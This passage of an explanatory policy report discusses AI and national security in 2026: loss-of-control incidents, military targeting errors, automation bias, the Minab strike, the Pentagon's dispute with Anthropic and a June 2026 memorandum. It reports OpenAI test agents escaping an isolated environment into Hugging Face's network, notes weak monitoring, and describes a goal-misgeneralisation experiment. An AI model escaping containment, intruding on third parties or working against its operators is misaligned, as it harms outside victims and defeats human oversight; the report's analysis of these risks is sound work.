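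AI agents can also act faster than human employees. After the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects its staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. That would be quick for a case involving a human employee, but an agent can do a great deal in that time.

The comparison with insider threats also leaves out third parties. OpenAI's agents were outsiders to Hugging Face. Insider controls protect the employer's own systems first, and an employer may spend too little on preventing harm to others unless a law or the threat of a lawsuit makes it spend more.

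### Is loss of control too speculative for security agencies?

Sceptics can argue that security agencies should leave loss of control to researchers, because the agencies have few AI experts and many human attackers to deal with, and people have never permanently lost control of an AI system. The US Commerce Department's preference for "demonstrable" risks fits this view. *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) reports a milder version from security experts, who say that established controls can largely manage hacking by AI agents.

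The summer's incidents show that loss of control is more than speculative. After the first two disclosures, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler wrote that they showed the risk was "no longer hypothetical" but did not establish a pattern across the industry. The British institute's incident and the German website have since made such a pattern more plausible.

The incidents are much weaker evidence for the worst case. Anthropic found no run in which Claude copied itself elsewhere or pursued a goal of its own, and OpenAI's agents were mostly trying to pass a test. The testers had also switched off safeguards and asked the models to hack something. But criminals will do the same, and OpenAI expects many other models, including open-weight ones, to become equally capable soon.

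The experts who trust established controls have a good case on prevention. Checking the internet connection could have prevented Anthropic's incidents. OpenAI's agents escaped an isolated environment that the company had tested, but monitoring tools the company already had would probably have limited the damage. Verma (2026) counters in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that the ability to detect loss of control has not kept up with what models can do, and the British monitoring results support her.

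A security agency can prepare for smaller incidents without believing in the worst case. It already helps hospitals and power companies detect intruders and cut them off, and the same work protects them from an agent that has escaped control, with little extra effort. The agency also needs to hear about accidents quickly. A developer that finds its agents in someone else's network can tell the victim what the agents were after and how they got in, information that a foreign intelligence service would never volunteer.

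## What changes when governments use the models themselves?

OpenAI's agents became a security problem by breaking into someone else's network. A model used by an army or an intelligence agency can also become one while doing its assigned job. If it mistranslates an intercepted phone call, officers may fire a missile at the wrong house, whereas a company chatbot that mistranslates a complaint gives a customer an unhelpful reply. The military error can kill civilians or widen a war even though no adversary caused it.

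Armies had this problem long before foundation models. CNAS's working paper *Off Target* (March 2026) describes two failures of the American Patriot air defence system. In 1991 a timing error in the software made a Patriot battery miss an incoming Scud missile, which killed 28 American soldiers. In 2003 Patriots shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three people. Engineers could trace such errors through the program's written rules, but they can't do this with a neural network because it has no such rules.

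### How speed and trust multiply errors

An error rate that looks low in a test can produce many mistakes in a war. For a model that proposes targets to human officers, the number depends on three things:

Mistaken strikes = targets × error rate × share of errors that officers miss

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model proposes 100 targets a day and gets 1% of them wrong, and that the officers who check them miss one error in five. That leads to one mistaken strike every five days. If the model instead proposes 1,000 targets a day, the same officers have a tenth of the time to check each one. If they then miss three errors in five, there will be six mistaken strikes a day, thirty times as many as before, even though the model is just as accurate.

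Trust in a model can have the same effect as haste. An officer who has just approved 99 good recommendations has little reason to doubt the hundredth. This tendency to trust automated recommendations too readily, called automation bias, may get worse as models improve, because officers see fewer errors that remind them to check. The US military has confirmed using "advanced AI tools" in its war with Iran and said that humans make the final decisions, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. How much protection this gives depends on how much time those humans have to decide and what information they can see.

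Errors can also pass from one program to the next. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and West, 2025) describes Israeli forces in Gaza using foundation models to transcribe and translate intercepted communications, although such models were less accurate in Arabic. The results may then have fed into other systems that recommended targets. Another algorithm used data from mobile phone masts to estimate how many civilians were nearby, without allowing for phones that were switched off or children who had none. An officer at the end of this process might see a name, an address and a low civilian count without knowing that each depended on a doubtful step.

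### What older engineering standards would require

Khlaaf and West, both of the AI Now Institute, argue that military AI faces looser limits on risk than nuclear power stations and other systems that can kill people when they fail. They cite Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the atomic bomb and later on commercial nuclear power. He thought that engineers should estimate a risk and that society, through its elected institutions, should decide how much of it to accept. For nuclear power he suggested an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people. Khlaaf and West object that with AI, the companies that build the models also decide how much risk is acceptable.

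In established practice, engineers begin with a particular use and a tolerable failure rate for it. They then write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system meets that standard in a defined environment. Aviation regulators, for example, certify a specific aircraft design against specific requirements. A foundation model's scores on general tests are less closely tied to a particular use and its requirements.

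Khlaaf and West illustrate the older approach with safety integrity levels, which limit how often a protective function may fail when needed. The last column shows how many failures each level allows in 1,000 uses.

| Level | Chance of failure each time | Failures in 1,000 uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% to 10% | 10 to 100 |
| 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 1 to 10 |
| 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 0.1 to 1 |
| 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | 0.01 to 0.1 |

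The invented targeting model, with its 1% error rate, would fall on the border between the two weakest levels. The comparison is rough, because engineers wrote these levels for functions such as an emergency shutdown, where success is easy to define. Khlaaf and West also don't give a measured error rate for any military foundation model, so their evidence that limits are missing is stronger than their evidence that limits are looser. But a missing limit is still a serious fault, because a commander can't tell whether a system is good enough without one. The EU's AI Act doesn't supply a limit either, because it exempts systems that governments use only for military or security purposes.

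They are least convincing when they reject human performance as a standard of comparison because AI fails in different and less predictable ways than people do. That is a good reason to count different kinds of mistake separately, but an army without the model will still choose targets, using tired analysts and old maps. If those analysts were wrong 3% of the time alone and 1% of the time with a model, refusing the model would lead to more deaths.

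The paper's claim that neural networks can't solve tasks outside their training data also looks wrong after Mythos Preview's attack on the HAWK signature scheme. But solving one new problem doesn't show that a model can be right about 1,000 targets in a day.

### The danger of waiting

The US Defense Department's January 2026 AI strategy gives the main argument for accepting less certainty. It calls for an "AI-first" fighting force and, as CNAS quotes it, accepts that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". An army that decides more slowly than its enemy can lose soldiers and wars, and China's army has been looking to build language models into its command and intelligence systems. Civilian engineers seldom face this problem. A power company, for example, can keep a new reactor switched off until it is ready without an enemy taking advantage of the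 delay.

CNAS calls the urgency of adopting these models for military use appropriate but thinks it makes alignment more important, because a commander gains nothing from adopting a system early if it has to be switched off after a disaster. Until recently, models weren't capable enough for the most consequential military work. As they improve, CNAS expects the main limit on their use to become whether commanders can trust them.

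Misalignment is also harder to deal with than ordinary unreliability. In one experiment that CNAS describes, researchers trained an agent to reach a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of an obstacle course. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the right-hand end. The fault hadn't shown in training because the intended goal and the learned goal led to the same place. A targeting system with this kind of fault could pass its tests, and making it more capable would only make it better at finding the wrong targets.

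War makes such surprises more likely, because enemies try to cause them and models face situations they weren't trained for. Developers also usually train models to be honest and harmless, while military work may call for secrecy, deception and force. CNAS recommends that agencies buy from at least two independent developers, so that one model can check another. It also recommends that agencies run exercises that assume a model is working against its operators.

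The strategy's comparison of risks probably holds for uses where mistakes can be corrected, but not for uses where they can't, such as a strike on the wrong building. If a model drafts a supply plan badly, someone can correct it the next morning, so there is little reason to wait for near-perfect reliability before using models for that work.

### The strike on a school in Minab

The US-Israeli war on Iran began on February 28, 2026. Palantir's Maven, a military targeting system that uses AI, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab, Iran. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) describes press reports that cite US officials and attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its own findings by November 26.

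Palantir says there is no evidence that its Maven software was at fault in the strike, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played.

These accounts don't establish whether an AI system proposed the school as a target, failed to flag it, or had nothing to do with it. The reported causes are also hard to separate. If a database wrongly listed the building as military, even a flawless model would have repeated the mistake, and a human planner might have too. AI could still have contributed by making the list of targets too long for anyone to check. To find out, investigators would need to know when someone last updated the entry for the building, what the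 system showed the officers, how long they looked at it, and who received the warnings.

Amodei's answer points to a difficulty with military use. A developer that can't see what happened on a classified network may not learn of a fault that also affects other users.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The US government moved to stop using Claude the day before the war began. The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, had used Claude in military operations since 2024, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). The department wanted to use the model for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

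Both sides had concerns about reliability. CNAS traces the confrontation partly to different views of how to handle unreliable or misaligned models in military work, while the Pentagon worried that a supplier could make a model unavailable when soldiers needed it. They also had reasonable grounds to disagree about authority, since an elected government may object to a company deciding which lawful operations the government can carry out, and a company may decline to sell a product for a use it considers dangerous.

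The government could have ended its contract with Anthropic and bought from someone else, but it went much further. On February 27 and March 3, President Trump and Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, labelled the company a "supply chain risk". They told all federal agencies to stop using its products permanently and barred defence contractors from any business with it, even work unrelated to the military. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out these measures and calls the government's record justifying them "slim".

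A supply chain risk normally means a supplier that could expose the government to spying or sabotage. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case history, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, reports Anthropic's objection that the Pentagon banned contractors from using Claude while requiring the company to keep supplying it for up to six months. These demands don't quite contradict each other, since an army may need time to replace a supplier it distrusts, but six months is a long time to rely on a suspected saboteur during a war.

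Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had used two laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on August 27 that the label was unlawful and violated the company's constitutional rights. She noted that the Pentagon had kept pursuing work with Anthropic after applying the label, which she found inconsistent with "a genuine fear" of sabotage.

The federal appeals court in Washington sided with the government on the other law. In April it declined to suspend the label, weighing a financial risk to one company against having judges manage how the military gets vital AI during a war. In its latest ruling, on September 25, it upheld the label two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it performing national security functions (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain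 risk*). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over whether Anthropic met the law's definition of a supply chain risk.

The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defence work. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The court had not ruled on the request by November 20. Morse thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed three major rulings for the executive since 2018, though three cases are weak evidence for a forecast (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

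The two courts could both be right, since they applied different laws, but they viewed the danger very differently. Katsas reasoned from what a developer could do, much as officials do with Chinese models. That approach is easier to justify when officials have no other protection. The Pentagon could reduce the danger of later tampering by running its own copy of a model and testing every new version before use, though that would not remove refusals the developer had already trained into the model.

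### The June 2026 memorandum

Trump gave a more general answer in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which he signed on June 5, a week before the export order against Anthropic's newest models. The memorandum directs the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster and groups its policies under adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability. Under adoption, agencies must make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals without delay". Under adaptation, they must use many suppliers, which fits CNAS's advice about independent models.

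The assurance section requires AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines reliability as performing "as required, without failure, under given conditions", but gives no failure rate. It also directs agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can block, disable, degrade or materially change a system the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026) relays an analysis by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, that links this clause directly to the Anthropic dispute.

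Part of the clause makes sound engineering sense, because an unannounced change by the developer could make earlier test results worthless. But requiring approval could also delay an urgent fix. It's also unclear whether a developer that trains a model to refuse certain tasks can "prevent use" in the clause's sense.

As far as the law allows, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against these policies. They can grant exceptions of up to a year where national security requires it, but must report each one to the White House within 30 days. Agencies may need exceptions often, because an agency that depends on the best model for hacking or intelligence can't easily replace it.

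The memorandum replaces President Biden's of October 2024, and its biggest change to testing is who does it. Biden's made the US AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, the government's main contact for developers' voluntary tests. Trump's gives the defence secretary, acting through the NSA's director, and the director of national intelligence 120 days, until early October, to write standard test methods. The commerce secretary, whose department houses CAISI, is not among the officials it addresses. This puts testing closer to people who know how soldiers and spies will use a model, which fits Khlaaf and West's emphasis on specific uses, but it also means that organisations in a hurry to adopt a system write the tests it has to pass.

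Accountability has changed less. Commanders and agency heads remain responsible for lawful use, and according to Fudan University, Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, sees significant continuity with Biden's approach. Trump's new memorandum forbids using AI to censor speech, embed ideological bias or carry out unlawful surveillance. But it cancels the guidance associated with the 2024 memorandum, presumably including a framework that banned some uses, such as removing people from decisions to launch nuclear weapons. The new memorandum's public text has no equivalent ban, though it orders a classified annex and an update to the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons.

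Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the overall change as a shift from putting governance first to putting speed first. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the American privacy group EPIC accuses the administration of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights. The memorandum creates no right enforceable in court, so a person harmed by a faulty system could not sue under it. Making a commander responsible for a model's mistakes does little to prevent them if the commander has no time to check its recommendations and no published failure rate to judge it by.

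### What national security professionals think

Many people in the field doubt that speed is worth the risk. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) describes a survey of national security professionals, from former under secretaries to retired generals and admirals. Of the respondents, 40% thought there was at least a 5% chance that an AI catastrophe would kill ten million or more people by 2050. And 61% thought the probability of catastrophe had already reached or passed the most they would accept to keep America's lead in AI. These views are hard to reconcile with the January strategy, though the strategy concerns the everyday risks of military adoption as well as the extreme ones.

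Respondents still worried more about other people's AI than about their own government's. Seventy-two percent ranked misuse by adversaries among the top three threats. A third expected humans to permanently lose control of an AI system within ten years. The survey closed before the summer's incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic.

The institute's announcement does not give the total number of respondents or explain how they were chosen, so the percentages may not represent the profession. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, supported the survey. People already concerned about AI may also have been more willing to answer 70 questions about it. The specialist groups were small, with 42 people answering on cybersecurity, 42 on nuclear weapons and 25 on chemical and biological weapons. In the cyber group, 57% expected attackers to gain the advantage in the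 near term. Even if those 42 people were a random sample, the true share could be from about 42% to 72%.

Among all respondents, 96% said that humans should make any decision to use nuclear weapons, a level of agreement too strong for sampling error to explain. But when the nuclear specialists ranked the main risks, 62% included automation bias under time pressure, and the same share included wrong or ambiguous advice from AI. Even if a president makes the final decision, they could have only a few minutes to make it and could base it on a false warning.
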